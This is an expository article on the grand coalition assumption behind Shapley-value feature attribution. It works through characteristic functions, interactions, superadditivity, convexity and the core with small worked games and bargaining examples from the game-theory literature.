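# The grand coalition assumption in game-theoretic feature attribution, and what happens without it

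## What does it mean to treat input features as players in a game?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a given input, such as a loan application, by giving each feature of the input (income, age, number of open accounts) a number for its contribution to that output. Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to want these numbers, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. Many popular methods, including SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), use formulas from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how people who work together can divide what they earn.

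These methods centre on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a rule for dividing a whole group's earnings among its members. This division makes sense if the whole group works together, which game theorists usually ensure by assuming that groups never lose by merging. This grand coalition assumption is not guaranteed to hold for the features of a trained model, where adding a feature can lower the output and two features can carry the same information.

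### Players, coalitions and worth

A cooperative game consists of a set of players, N = {1, …, n}, and a characteristic function v, also known as the value function. Any subset S of the players is a coalition, and v assigns it a number v(S), its worth. The empty coalition has worth v(∅) = 0. The grand coalition is N, the coalition of all players.

In their Harvard lecture notes *Feature Attribution*, Acharya and de Raaij (2026) give the example of a parliament with six seats. Party 1 holds three seats, party 2 holds two and party 3 holds one, and a bill needs four votes. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 if it cannot, so {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} are worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the change in worth when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Party 3 contributes 1 when it joins party 1 alone,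 and 0 when it joins parties 1 and 2, who already have the votes. A player's contribution therefore depends on who is already in the coalition, and any rule for dividing v(N), the worth of all the players together, must specify how to weight these cases.

### From a prediction to a game

In feature attribution, the players are the input features (or groups of them), and the grand coalition is the complete input. The analyst decides which coalitions to evaluate, so saying that income "joins" a coalition with age is a metaphor.

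The worth of an incomplete coalition is awkward to define because a model that takes four numbers cannot run on two. The usual solution is to keep the features in S at their actual values and fill in the others. Acharya and de Raaij show the options on the input (3, 8, 2, 5) with S = {1,2}. If the analyst has fixed a baseline of 9 for every feature, the model runs on (3, 8, 9, 9). Alternatively, the last two numbers can come from rows of a dataset, and v(S) is the average output over many draws. Marginal completion draws from all rows, while conditional completion draws only from rows that begin with 3 and 8. This preserves the correlations in the data but may leave few or no rows to draw from.

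A subtraction completes the construction. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, write z(x, r, S) for the composite input that agrees with the actual input x on the features in S and with a reference input r on the rest. For a model f, the game with a single reference is then

v(S) = f(z(x, r, S)) − f(r).

With no features present, the composite input is r, so v(∅) = 0. With all of them present, it is x, so v(N) = f(x) − f(r). The total to be divided among the features is therefore the difference between the prediction and the reference output. When the values that fill in for absent features come from data, the model's average output replaces f(r). Some researchers leave out the subtraction, which doesn't change the Shapley value. As Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, the formula contains only differences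 between worths, so a constant added to all of them cancels. The total is then written as v(N) − v(∅) instead of v(N).

The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses apartment prices as its example. A model predicts €300,000 for a 50 m² apartment on the second floor, with a park nearby and a ban on cats. Its average prediction is €310,000. To find what the cat ban contributes to the coalition of park and area, the analyst picks another apartment at random and substitutes its floor for the original. The model then predicts €310,000 with the cat ban and €320,000 when the cat rule also comes from the other apartment, so the ban's marginal contribution in this draw is −€10,000. Averaging over repeated draws gives a steadier estimate. The final attribution might be €30,000 for the park, €10,000 for the area, €0 for the floor and −€50,000 for the cat ban.

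Those shares add up to −€10,000, the worth of the grand coalition in this game. A negative worth would be odd for a business partnership, and Acharya and de Raaij exclude it in their notes by defining v as non-negative. Merrick and Taly allow v to be any real number, which is necessary for prediction games because a prediction can be below its reference as well as above it.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

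Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, in random order, and each receives his or her marginal contribution to the coalition already inside. The Shapley value of player i is the average of this amount over all n! orders. Grouping the orders by the coalition S that player i finds in the room gives the formula

φ_i(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can arrive in |S|! ways, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. In the parliament, party 1 turns a losing coalition into a winning one whenever it does not come first, which happens in four of the six orders. Its Shapley value is 2/3, and the other parties get 1/6 each, although party 2 has twice the seats of party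 3.

With two players the formula shrinks to

φ_1 = ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})] + ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)],

and likewise for player 2 with the labels exchanged.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies these four axioms. Efficiency, which some papers call completeness, requires the shares to add up to v(N). Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who contribute equally to every coalition they could join. Linearity requires each player's share in a weighted sum of two games to be the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two games. Dummy requires a share of zero for a player who doesn't change the worth of any coalition.

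The Shapley value satisfies efficiency because the players' marginal contributions in any one order sum to v(N) − v(∅). Each contribution is the difference between two successive worths, so the intermediate worths cancel. The sum is the same for every order, and therefore for the average. This proof does not assume that larger coalitions are worth more, so the Shapley value exists and satisfies efficiency for any characteristic function. The formula still works without the grand coalition assumption, but the reason for dividing v(N) is then in doubt, and so is the meaning of the shares.

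A random forest's output is the average of its decision trees' outputs, so by linearity an analyst can compute a feature's Shapley value for each tree and average the results. Merrick and Taly use the same axiom to show that, under marginal completion, attributions with references from a dataset are averages of the attributions for single references.

### Interactions and dividends

A Shapley value compresses all of a player's marginal contributions into one number, and what gets lost is how they vary with the company. The pairwise interaction measures that variation. For players i and j and a coalition T that contains neither,

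I_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

Rearranged, this is i's marginal contribution when j is present minus its marginal contribution when j is absent, and swapping i and j gives the same number. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) describe a positive interaction as synergy between the two features and a negative one as redundancy.

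The Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, starts from the coalition instead. The dividend m(S) is the part of v(S) that no smaller coalition inside S accounts for. One computes it from the smallest coalitions up. A single player's dividend is what that player is worth alone, and a pair's dividend is the pair's worth minus the two single dividends. A larger coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside it. The worth of any coalition is therefore its own dividend plus those of all the smaller coalitions inside it.

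For a pair of players, the dividend equals their interaction when no other players are present, m({i,j}) = I_ij(∅). The two can differ once a third player is present, because the interaction then also includes any effect that needs all three players, I_12({3}) = m({1,2}) + m({1,2,3}). Dividends also give a second way to compute the Shapley value. Each coalition's dividend, positive or negative, is split equally among its members, and a player's Shapley value is the sum of its shares.

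### Three games on two features

Three small models, each with two binary features, illustrate these definitions. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so a present feature has the value 1 and an absent one has the value 0. AND outputs 1 if both features are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR (exclusive or) if exactly one is. All three output 0 at the baseline, so there is no baseline output to subtract.

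| Game | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Shapley value of each feature | Interaction I_12(∅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In AND, each feature alone has a dividend of 0 and the pair has a dividend of 1, so each feature gets ½. In OR, each feature alone has a dividend of 1, but the two together are worth only 1, so the pair's dividend is −1 and each feature gets 1 − ½ = ½. In XOR, feature 1 contributes +1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, which averages to 0. The change from the first case to the second is the interaction of −2.

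AND and OR thus receive identical Shapley values, although AND returns 1 only when both features are 1, while OR returns 1 when either is. The difference matters to anyone acting on the explanation, because setting one feature back to 0 reverses the output of AND, while OR keeps its output until both have changed. The shares of ½ and ½ don't distinguish the two cases, but the sign of the interaction does. XOR's shares of zero are even harder to interpret, since a model that ignored both features and always returned 0 would receive the same shares.

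These numbers are for the all-zero baseline. If we instead draw the references uniformly from the four possible inputs, each feature's Shapley value is 0.375 in AND and 0.125 in OR. The interactions shrink to +0.25 and −0.25 but keep their signs.

Real data can unbalance the game further, as Merrick and Taly show with a toy system that recommends applicants to a moving company. One version recommends only men who lift well, so it is the AND of two features, sex and lifting ability. In the data, 10% of applicants are women who lift poorly, 40% are men who lift poorly and 50% are men who lift well. When a man who lifts well is compared with a woman who lifts poorly, his two features share the credit equally. When he is compared with a man who lifts poorly, lifting gets all the credit because the two applicants are the same sex. When he is compared with another man who lifts well, neither feature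 gets credit because the applicants do not differ. Weighting the three comparisons by their frequency gives 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. AND is symmetric in its two inputs, so the imbalance comes entirely from the mix of applicants used for comparison.

A second version of the system recommends every man and ignores lifting. Under conditional completion, lifting still receives 0.05, as much as being male. Every good lifter in the data is a man, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1, just as learning that he is male does. Each feature alone is worth 0.1, and so is the pair. These are the values of the OR game divided by ten, even though the model uses only one feature. Whether features complement or duplicate each other therefore depends on the game the analyst has built, and the model's own logic is only one part of that game.

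### Three meanings of "non-cooperative"

The word "non-cooperative" has three unrelated meanings in this literature. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, used it for games without coalitions, in which each participant chooses a strategy independently of the others. It can also describe a game that has coalitions but in which players gain nothing by joining together, as in XOR, where either feature alone is worth more than the two together. In some attribution papers, such as *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023), it means only that v(∅) is not zero, which is true of marginal and conditional games unless one subtracts the average output.

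## Why does cooperative game theory assume that all players join?

Arithmetic guarantees that Shapley values add up to v(N) in every game, but not that v(N) is the right amount for the players to divide. Game theorists justify that amount with an argument about people who are free to merge their groups.

### The merging argument

Take two groups, S and T, with no members in common. Apart, they earn v(S) and v(T). If they merge, the members can carry on exactly as before, and the merged group then earns v(S) + v(T). They may also find something better to do, such as buying a machine that neither group could afford. Merging therefore cannot lower the total:

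v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

A game is superadditive if any two disjoint coalitions earn at least as much together as they do separately. Merging groups two at a time therefore never lowers their total earnings. Since repeated merging eventually puts everyone in one coalition, v(N) is at least as large as the combined earnings under any division of the players into separate groups.

Suppose the separate groups earn 20 in total and the grand coalition would earn 26. The players can pay each person what they earned before and share out the extra 6, which leaves everyone better off. Players who understand this would form the grand coalition, and for the same reason they would divide all 26. The efficiency axiom thus follows from the players' interests. They must still decide how to divide v(N), and the Shapley value is one answer.

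The argument assumes that players can negotiate and make binding agreements at no cost, and that they can pay one another. It also assumes that the merged group is free to let its members work as they did before, and that a group's earnings do not depend on how the outsiders organise themselves.

### From von Neumann and Morgenstern to Shapley

Cooperative game theory began with von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which assumes that everyone in the economy wants a single monetary good that people can divide and transfer freely. It defines a coalition's worth as the amount its members can guarantee themselves even if everyone else unites against them. This definition makes the merging argument a proof. S has a joint plan that secures v(S) whatever the outsiders do, and T has one that secures v(T), so if the merged coalition follows both plans, it secures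 at least v(S) + v(T). Superadditivity therefore doesn't have to be assumed when worths are computed from the rules of a game in this way.

Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, adopts this framework and lists the assumptions inherited from it: utility is objective and transferable, "games are cooperative affairs", and the characteristic function represents them adequately. The paper's definition of a game also requires superadditivity, so the merging argument holds for every game in the original theorem.

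Shapley's stated aim was to put a number on the prospect of having to play a game, so that the theory could handle situations in which one possible outcome is another game. This had little to do with dividing a team's earnings. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described the value as a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random". Chance first picks the coalition's size, with every size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, and then picks a coalition of that size from the other players. On this reading, the value is a forecast of what a player can expect, and it doesn't require anyone to have agreed to a division. But the forecast still averages over joining orders that all end with every player in the coalition.

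In 1971 Shapley studied convex games, in which a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition it joins grows. AND is an example, since each feature adds 0 alone and 1 when the other is present. Convexity supports the grand coalition much more strongly than superadditivity does, because after each new member joins, the remaining outsiders have at least as much reason to join as before.

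### The formula and the reason for dividing v(N)

In *Computational Coalition Formation*, Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings note that the Shapley value is usually defined for superadditive games, in which game theorists can assume that the grand coalition forms. In other games, the players may have a better option than forming the grand coalition.

An example with three farmers shows how this can happen. Farmers 1 and 2 have neighbouring fields and can share a harvester. Farmer 3 grows a different crop and gains nothing from working with either of them. Two farmers can keep an eye on each other's work, but when all three pool their income, each takes less care, because most of any loss falls on the others. Their yearly earnings, in thousands of euros, are

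v({1}) = v({2}) = 3, v({3}) = 5, v({1,2}) = 10, v({1,3}) = v({2,3}) = 8, v(N) = 12.

The farmers can organise themselves in five ways.

| Arrangement | Total earnings |
|---|---|
| All three separate | 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 |
| {1,2} and {3} | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| {1,3} and {2} | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| {2,3} and {1} | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Grand coalition | 12 |

A farmer's Shapley value is the average of what he adds across the six orders in which the farmers can join. Farmer 3 adds 12 − 10 = 2 in the two orders where he comes last and 5 in the other four, so his value is (2 × 2 + 4 × 5)/6 = 4. Farmer 1 adds 4 in the two orders where he comes last, 7 in the order where he joins second, after farmer 2, and 3 in the other three, which also averages to 4. By symmetry, farmer 2 gets 4 as well.

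The shares add up to 12. But if farmers 1 and 2 work together, split their 10 equally and leave farmer 3 alone, everyone earns 5. All three earn less in the grand coalition, and no other division of the 12 can fix this, because farmers 1 and 2 need at least 10 between them to match what they can earn as a pair, and farmer 3 needs 5. The game is monotone, meaning that each farmer who joins a coalition raises its earnings, but that isn't enough to make the grand coalition worth joining.

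The problem is easy to miss because "efficiency" has two meanings. Economists call an arrangement efficient if no other arrangement produces a larger total, and by that standard the farmers should split up. The Shapley shares still satisfy the efficiency axiom, because it only requires them to sum to v(N). The two meanings agree when v(N) is the largest total available, which the merging argument was supposed to establish.

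Changing the definition of worth would restore the agreement. If the three farmers could form a company in which 1 and 2 ran their fields together and 3 worked alone, the company would earn 15, and the Shapley value would give each farmer 5. This adjusted function, called the superadditive cover, assigns each coalition the largest total its members could earn by dividing themselves into groups. Using it is reasonable if the merged farmers can still work separately, but they can't if pooling their income is what makes them careless.

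Efficiency is also needed to single out the Shapley value. Elkind and colleagues compare the Shapley value with the Banzhaf index, which averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players, with equal weight on each, and satisfies the other three axioms but not efficiency. In a game where N is worth 1 and every smaller coalition is worth 0, the Shapley value gives each player 1/n, while the Banzhaf index gives each 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so ten players together receive about 0.02. For the farmers, the Banzhaf index gives 4.25 each, or 12.75 in total, which matches neither the 12 of the grand coalition nor the 15 of the best split. Someone who saw no reason to divide v(N) would therefore need another reason to prefer the Shapley value.

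Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state that the solutions they cover assume the grand coalition and have "attractive interpretations only for cohesive games", meaning games in which no set of separate groups earns more in total than N. But game theorists usually divide v(N) in simple games, which are monotone and have only the worths 0 and 1, even where superadditivity fails, as Elkind and colleagues point out. OR is a simple game that is not superadditive, since each feature alone is worth 1 and the two together are also worth only 1.

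### Why players may stay in separate groups

In *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974), Aumann and Drèze discuss two farmers whose merged farm might produce less than their separate ones, despite a better division of labour, because the farmers might become careless. They found superadditivity "intuitively rather compelling" but gave several reasons why a game from a real application could lack it. Acting together may be difficult, costly or illegal, or the players may not want to do it. Even a group that can act together may be unable to share the proceeds, because the law restricts payments between members or because each payment has a cost.

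For example, if the law forbids coalitions above a certain size, the analyst can set the worth of those coalitions to minus infinity. The merging argument then fails at its first step, because the merged group is not allowed to do what its parts did separately.

Earlier writers had used the same obstacles (poor communication, antitrust law, personal ties) to explain why players form separate groups, but left the characteristic function v unchanged. Aumann and Drèze reject this as inconsistent. Players bargaining inside a group support their demands by pointing to other coalitions they could join. If the law forbids one of those coalitions, players can neither form it nor use it as a threat, so the obstacle belongs in v, where it affects both. The grand coalition is then a reasonable prediction if v(N) is as large as the best total from any split. If v(N) is smaller, players lose a major incentive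 to form the grand coalition. They may still fail to reach the best split, because the poor communication that lowered v(N) can also prevent them from finding it.

Some groups stay separate even though merging would bring in more money. Aumann and Drèze's example is the academic world, which is divided into countries. The United States could probably hire every professor in Israel at a higher salary, yet most of them stay because they prefer to live at home. The characteristic function v could include this preference as a sum of money, but the preference is hard to measure, and professors would struggle to convince their colleagues of its size. They might also agree to leave it out. A professor who is known to love the country too much to leave has little bargaining power over salary, so counting the preference would mean paying the most attached people least. In that case it is better to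 define v in purely monetary terms and take the division into countries as given.

### When merging pays and players still refuse

Aumann and Drèze give another example, which they credit to the game theorist Michael Maschler, in which the players have no outside reason to stay apart. Each of three players is worth 0 alone, any pair is worth 8, and all three together are worth 9. The game is superadditive, and with equal shares the grand coalition gives each player 3. Suppose players 1 and 2 happen to have lunch without player 3. They can agree to form a pair and take 4 each, which lowers the total by 1 but leaves both better off than in the grand coalition.

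In principle, they could do better still by offering player 3 a share of ½ and dividing the remaining 8½. Maschler argues that they would not risk it. Once player 3 joins the bargaining, he can offer either of them a better deal to desert the other, and the result is unpredictable. The merging argument compares only totals, so it shows that an agreement exists that everyone would prefer, but not that the players would reach it once they started bargaining.

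De Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, formalize this in two stages. Players first choose whom to bargain with, and each group then divides its worth by the Shapley value. In one of their examples, v(N) = 18, the pairs are worth v({a,b}) = 16, v({a,c}) = 14 and v({b,c}) = 12, and single players are worth nothing. The Shapley value of the full game is 7 for a, 6 for b and 5 for c. If a and b form a pair, each gets 8, which is more than either can get in any other group. They therefore leave c out, c gets nothing, and 2 of the 18 units are lost.

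The result depends on the strong assumption that everyone commits to the Shapley value in advance. Without that commitment, c would be willing to join for a share of 1, and the other two players would gain from accepting. The result is therefore awkward for anyone who defends the Shapley value as the agreement that self-interested players would reach. The Shapley value is meant to divide the grand coalition's earnings fairly, but in this game it gives two of the three players a reason to prevent that coalition from forming.

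The problem disappears if the game is convex, meaning that a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition it joins grows. The example is not convex, because a adds 16 when joining b alone but only 6 when joining b and c. In a convex game, each player's Shapley share is at least as large in the grand coalition as in any smaller group. De Clippel and Serrano prove that if marginal contributions always strictly grow, every player likes the grand coalition best, whatever the others do. Superadditivity is enough to make v(N) the largest total, but in this model the players need a condition closer to convexity to want to form N.

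De Clippel and Serrano know of only one earlier paper, by Prakash Shenoy in 1979, that studied such a two-stage process for characteristic functions. Shenoy treated the choice of partners as a problem in its own right, which is left out of the usual theory because that theory starts from the division of v(N). He showed that the problem may have no stable solution, because under every arrangement some players would rather leave and form their own group. He proposed a dynamic solution for such cases.

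### When outsiders benefit

A characteristic function gives each coalition a single number, whatever the other players do. It therefore leaves out externalities, such as the effects that competing companies and trading nations have on one another's earnings. This is a serious limitation when the players are people, and Maskin suggests in *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics* that it may be one reason economists make so little use of cooperative theory. The omission is harmless in feature attribution, because the worth of a coalition of features depends only on which features are in it.

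Maskin took up the problem in his presidential address to the Econometric Society in 2003. He replaced the characteristic function with a partition function, in which a coalition's worth can depend on how the other players are grouped, and had the players bargain in a fixed order. The first player offers the second money to join him. If the second refuses, the two make rival offers to the third player, and the bidding continues until everyone has had an offer. Maskin concluded that the grand coalition forms if coalitions do not benefit outsiders, but may not form if they do.

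Free riding can keep the grand coalition from forming, as de Clippel and Serrano show with an example from Maskin's address. Any two of three players can produce a public good, such as a flood barrier, that also protects the third. The grand coalition is worth 24, and the pairs are worth v({a,b}) = 12, v({a,c}) = 13 and v({b,c}) = 14. A player who stays out while the other two cooperate gets 9, and if all three stay apart, nobody gets anything. The grand coalition has the largest total, since the best alternative is 14 + 9 = 23. But its Shapley shares are 7.5, 8 and 8.5, so each player would rather stay out and collect 9 while the other two cooperate.

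If the players announce their choices in turn, the first chooses to stay alone. The other two can then either cooperate for 6 to 7 each or end up with nothing, so they cooperate. The total is 21, 22 or 23, depending on who moved first. When de Clippel and Serrano change only the free rider's payoff, from 9 to 0, the grand coalition becomes every player's best option, so the externality is the only reason it doesn't form in the original game.

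In their comment, de Clippel and Serrano also correct Maskin, whose proofs cover only three players. They found a four-player game without externalities in which his procedure still fails to produce the grand coalition. All four players together are worth 120, but in one bargaining order they form two pairs worth 100 and 10. Maskin had also shown for three players that, without externalities, a player's average payoff over all orders equals the Shapley value. This can fail with four players. In one such game, where the grand coalition is worth 10, player a's average payoff is 3 but a's Shapley value is 3.25.

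Later work with different bargaining rules also casts doubt on the inference that everyone will merge if merging is profitable. In *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, Montero (2021) chooses each proposer at random and assumes that any set of coalitions profits from merging. The players then reach an agreement without delay, but not always the one with the largest total payoff. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Ray and Vohra (2025) derive which coalitions can survive instead of assuming the answer, and apply their theory to public goods and research partnerships. De Clippel and Serrano acknowledge that other procedures lead to the grand coalition with or without externalities, so the prediction for human players depends on how they negotiate as well as on what each coalition is worth.

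## Which conditions on the characteristic function express the assumption?

Features do not negotiate, so in feature attribution the grand coalition assumption can only be a claim about the characteristic function v. The table lists seven conditions that game theorists use to make such a claim, roughly from weak to strong. S and T are any coalitions, i is any player outside S, and m(S) is the Harsanyi dividend of S.

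| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Zero on the empty set | v(∅) = 0 | Without players there is no worth |
| Non-negativity | v(S) ≥ 0 | No coalition makes a loss |
| Monotonicity | v(S) ≤ v(T) if S ⊆ T | Adding players never lowers the worth |
| Zero-monotonicity | v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S) + v({i}) | A player adds at least his or her solo worth |
| Superadditivity | v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) if S and T are disjoint | Merging never lowers the total |
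| Convexity | v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) | Marginal contributions never shrink as the coalition grows |
| Non-negative dividends | m(S) ≥ 0 if S is not empty | No group of players has a negative joint effect |

The names of these conditions vary between papers. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) uses "weakly superadditive" for zero-monotone games. Games with non-negative dividends are "positive" or "totally monotonic" in *Positivity and convexity in incomplete cooperative games* (2020) and "totally positive" in *Some game theoretic marketing attribution models* (2020).

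A test for superadditivity can give the wrong answer if v(∅) is not 0. Suppose a model outputs 11 when both features are present and 10 otherwise. If the analyst forgets to subtract the baseline output of 10, each feature alone appears to be worth 10 and the pair 11. Superadditivity then seems to fail, because 11 is less than 20. After the subtraction, the worths are 0, 0 and 1, and superadditivity holds. Convexity doesn't have this problem, because its formula has two worths on each side, so a constant added to every coalition's worth cancels.

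### Convexity and pairwise interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) prove in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* that a game is convex exactly when every pairwise interaction I_ij(R) is zero or positive, for all players i and j and every coalition R that contains neither.

One direction takes a single substitution. If the game is convex, apply the formula to S = R ∪ {i} and T = R ∪ {j}. Their union is R ∪ {i,j} and their intersection is R, so

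v(R ∪ {i,j}) + v(R) ≥ v(R ∪ {i}) + v(R ∪ {j}).

Moving everything to the left gives I_ij(R) ≥ 0.

For the other direction, suppose that no interaction is negative. When player j joins a coalition R, player i's marginal contribution changes by I_ij(R), so it does not decrease. Any larger coalition containing R can be built by adding players to R one at a time, so player i contributes at least as much to the larger coalition as to R.

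Now take any two coalitions S and T, and let the players who are in T but not in S join one by one. If they start from S ∩ T, they end at T and add v(T) − v(S ∩ T) in total. If they start from S, they end at S ∪ T and add v(S ∪ T) − v(S). At every step, the coalition that started from S contains the one that started from S ∩ T, so the newcomer adds at least as much to it. Hence

v(S ∪ T) − v(S) ≥ v(T) − v(S ∩ T),

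which is the convexity formula with its terms rearranged.

The theorem also makes convexity easier to check. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, so using the formula directly means checking about half a million pairs of coalitions. With the theorem, it is enough to check 11,520 interactions, one for each of the 45 pairs of features with each of the 256 coalitions of the other eight. A single negative interaction shows that the game is not convex.

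### Which conditions imply which

Convexity implies superadditivity, because the intersection term in the convexity inequality is v(∅) = 0 when two coalitions are disjoint. Superadditivity implies zero-monotonicity, which is the superadditivity inequality with a single player as one of the two coalitions.

Non-negative dividends imply all the other conditions. Since worths are sums of dividends, the interaction I_ij(T) is the sum of the dividends of every coalition made up of i, j and any members of T. If no dividend is negative, no interaction can be negative, so the game is convex. Player i's marginal contribution to S is also a sum of dividends, so it can't be negative either, and the game is monotone.

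Monotonicity is harder to relate to the grand coalition assumption. With v(∅) = 0, it implies non-negativity, since every coalition contains the empty one. Elkind and colleagues also derive monotonicity from superadditivity, using their assumption that no coalition has a negative worth. If T contains S, then v(T) is at least v(S) plus the worth of the remaining members of T, and so at least v(S). *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* (Patil and Främling, 2023) also builds non-negativity into its definition of a game, although in feature attribution a coalition's worth can be negative, because a prediction can fall below its reference.

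A model that ignores feature 1 and lowers its output by 1 when feature 2 is present gives a game with v({1}) = 0, v({2}) = −1 and v({1,2}) = −1. This game is superadditive, because the pair is worth the sum of its members, and convex, because the interaction is 0. It is not monotone, because adding feature 2 to feature 1 lowers the worth from 0 to −1. A game can therefore be superadditive, and even convex, when a feature lowers the output.

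In a zero-monotone game, each player who joins a coalition adds at least their solo worth. If no player has a negative solo worth, the coalition's worth cannot fall when someone joins, so the game is monotone. Every superadditive game is zero-monotone, so non-negativity and superadditivity together imply monotonicity, and it need not be listed as a separate condition.

### Games that separate the conditions

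XOR is non-negative but not monotone, since its worth falls from 1 to 0 when the second feature joins. Acharya and de Raaij give another example of a game that isn't monotone. Three students leave Harvard Square by taxi, and a coalition's worth is the money its members save by sharing a ride. The students going to the Museum of Science and Boston Common save $6 together. If the student going to MIT joins them, the detour raises the fare to $40, more than the $33 for three separate taxis. The three students would rather ride separately, so the grand coalition is worth 0.

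OR is monotone but neither superadditive nor zero-monotone. With two players, zero-monotonicity, superadditivity and convexity all reduce to one inequality, v({1,2}) ≥ v({1}) + v({2}), so two-feature examples can't show how they differ.

With three players, zero-monotonicity and superadditivity are equivalent, because one of any two disjoint coalitions must be a single player. With four players, a game can be zero-monotone without being superadditive. In a voting game from the chapter by Elkind and colleagues, any two of four equal players have enough votes to win, so coalitions of two or more are worth 1 and single players are worth 0. Adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth, so the game is zero-monotone. But two disjoint pairs are worth 2 in total and the grand coalition is worth only 1, so the game is not superadditive.

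A family of three-player games shows that the remaining conditions differ. Suppose each player is worth 0 alone, each pair is worth 1, and all three together are worth w. The game is superadditive if w is at least 1, since a pair and the third player earn a total of 1 separately. The interaction between any two players is 1 when the third is absent and w − 2 when the third is present, so the game is convex if w is at least 2. The dividend of all three players is w minus the three pair dividends, or w − 3, so all dividends are non-negative only if w is at least 3.

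At w = 1 the game is a majority vote among three players, which is superadditive but not convex, because the third player adds nothing once two have won. At w = 2 the game is convex, but the grand coalition's dividend is −1. At w = 3 every pair has a project worth 1, and the grand coalition completes all three with no gain or loss from combining them.

| Game | Non-negative | Monotone | Zero-monotone | Superadditive | Convex | Dividends ≥ 0 |
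|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| OR | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Any two of four players win | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Majority of three (w = 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Three players, w = 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Three players, w = 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Feature 2 lowers the output by 1 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

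### What the conditions guarantee

Zero-monotonicity guarantees that the Shapley value is individually rational, meaning that each player i receives at least v({i}), the amount that player could earn alone. This follows because the Shapley value averages a player's marginal contributions, and under zero-monotonicity none of them is smaller than v({i}). *Cooperation in Subset Team Games* (2009) derives the same guarantee from superadditivity, a stronger condition than the proof needs.

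Without it, a player's Shapley value can be lower than what the player is worth alone. Farmer 3 could earn 5 alone but adds only 2 when he joins the other two farmers, and his Shapley value is 4. In OR, each feature is worth 1 alone and receives ½.

Individual rationality only compares each player's payoff with what that player could get alone. In the game where any two of four players win, each player's Shapley value is ¼, which is more than the solo worth of 0, but two players who leave together can get ½ each. Superadditivity rules out games like this because it makes v(N) the largest total the players can get, however they split into groups. It does not ensure that any division of v(N) gives every group at least what it could get on its own.

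The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. A division x gives player i the amount x_i, and it is in the core if the shares add up to v(N) and every coalition S receives at least v(S) in total. In the three-player majority vote, each pair has value 1, so each pair would need to receive at least 1. Adding these three requirements counts each player twice, so twice the total would have to be at least 3. The total is 1, so the core is empty.

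The same sum explains two of the bargaining examples. In Maschler's story, each pair is worth 8 and all three players together are worth 9, so the pair values add up to 24, which is more than twice v(N), or 18. In de Clippel and Serrano's game, the pair values add up to 42, and twice v(N) is 36. Both games are superadditive, but under any division of v(N) some pair could do better by leaving.

*Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games* (Abe and Nakada, 2021) restates the exact condition for a non-empty core, which Bondareva and Shapley found in the 1960s. Suppose a coalition can operate for part of a year and earn that fraction of its worth, and each player has one year to divide among the coalitions it belongs to. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable earns more than v(N). If three players form all three pairs for half a year each, they use up their time and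 earn half the pairs' combined worth. In the three-player family this is 1.5, so the core is non-empty only if w is at least 1.5. Any split of the players into separate groups that work all year is also a timetable, so a game with a non-empty core is always cohesive.

Convexity guarantees that the core is non-empty and contains the Shapley value. Shapley (1965) proved this in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, six years before the published paper. The argument starts with a single joining order in which each player receives their marginal contribution. When a member of any coalition C joins, the earlier members of C are already there, perhaps with some outsiders. Because the game is convex, the outsiders cannot reduce what the newcomer adds. The members of C together therefore receive at least v(C), the total they would have added by joining in the same order without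 outsiders.

This holds for every coalition, so every joining order produces a division in the core. Each of these divisions gives every coalition C at least v(C), so their average, the Shapley value, does too.

This argument fails when an interaction is negative. Suppose I_ij(T) is negative, and let the members of T join first, then j, then i, then everyone else. Together, T and i receive v(T) + v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {j}). This is less than v(T ∪ {i}) by the size of the interaction, so the coalition T ∪ {i} would do better by leaving. In a game that isn't convex, at least one joining order therefore produces a division outside the core.

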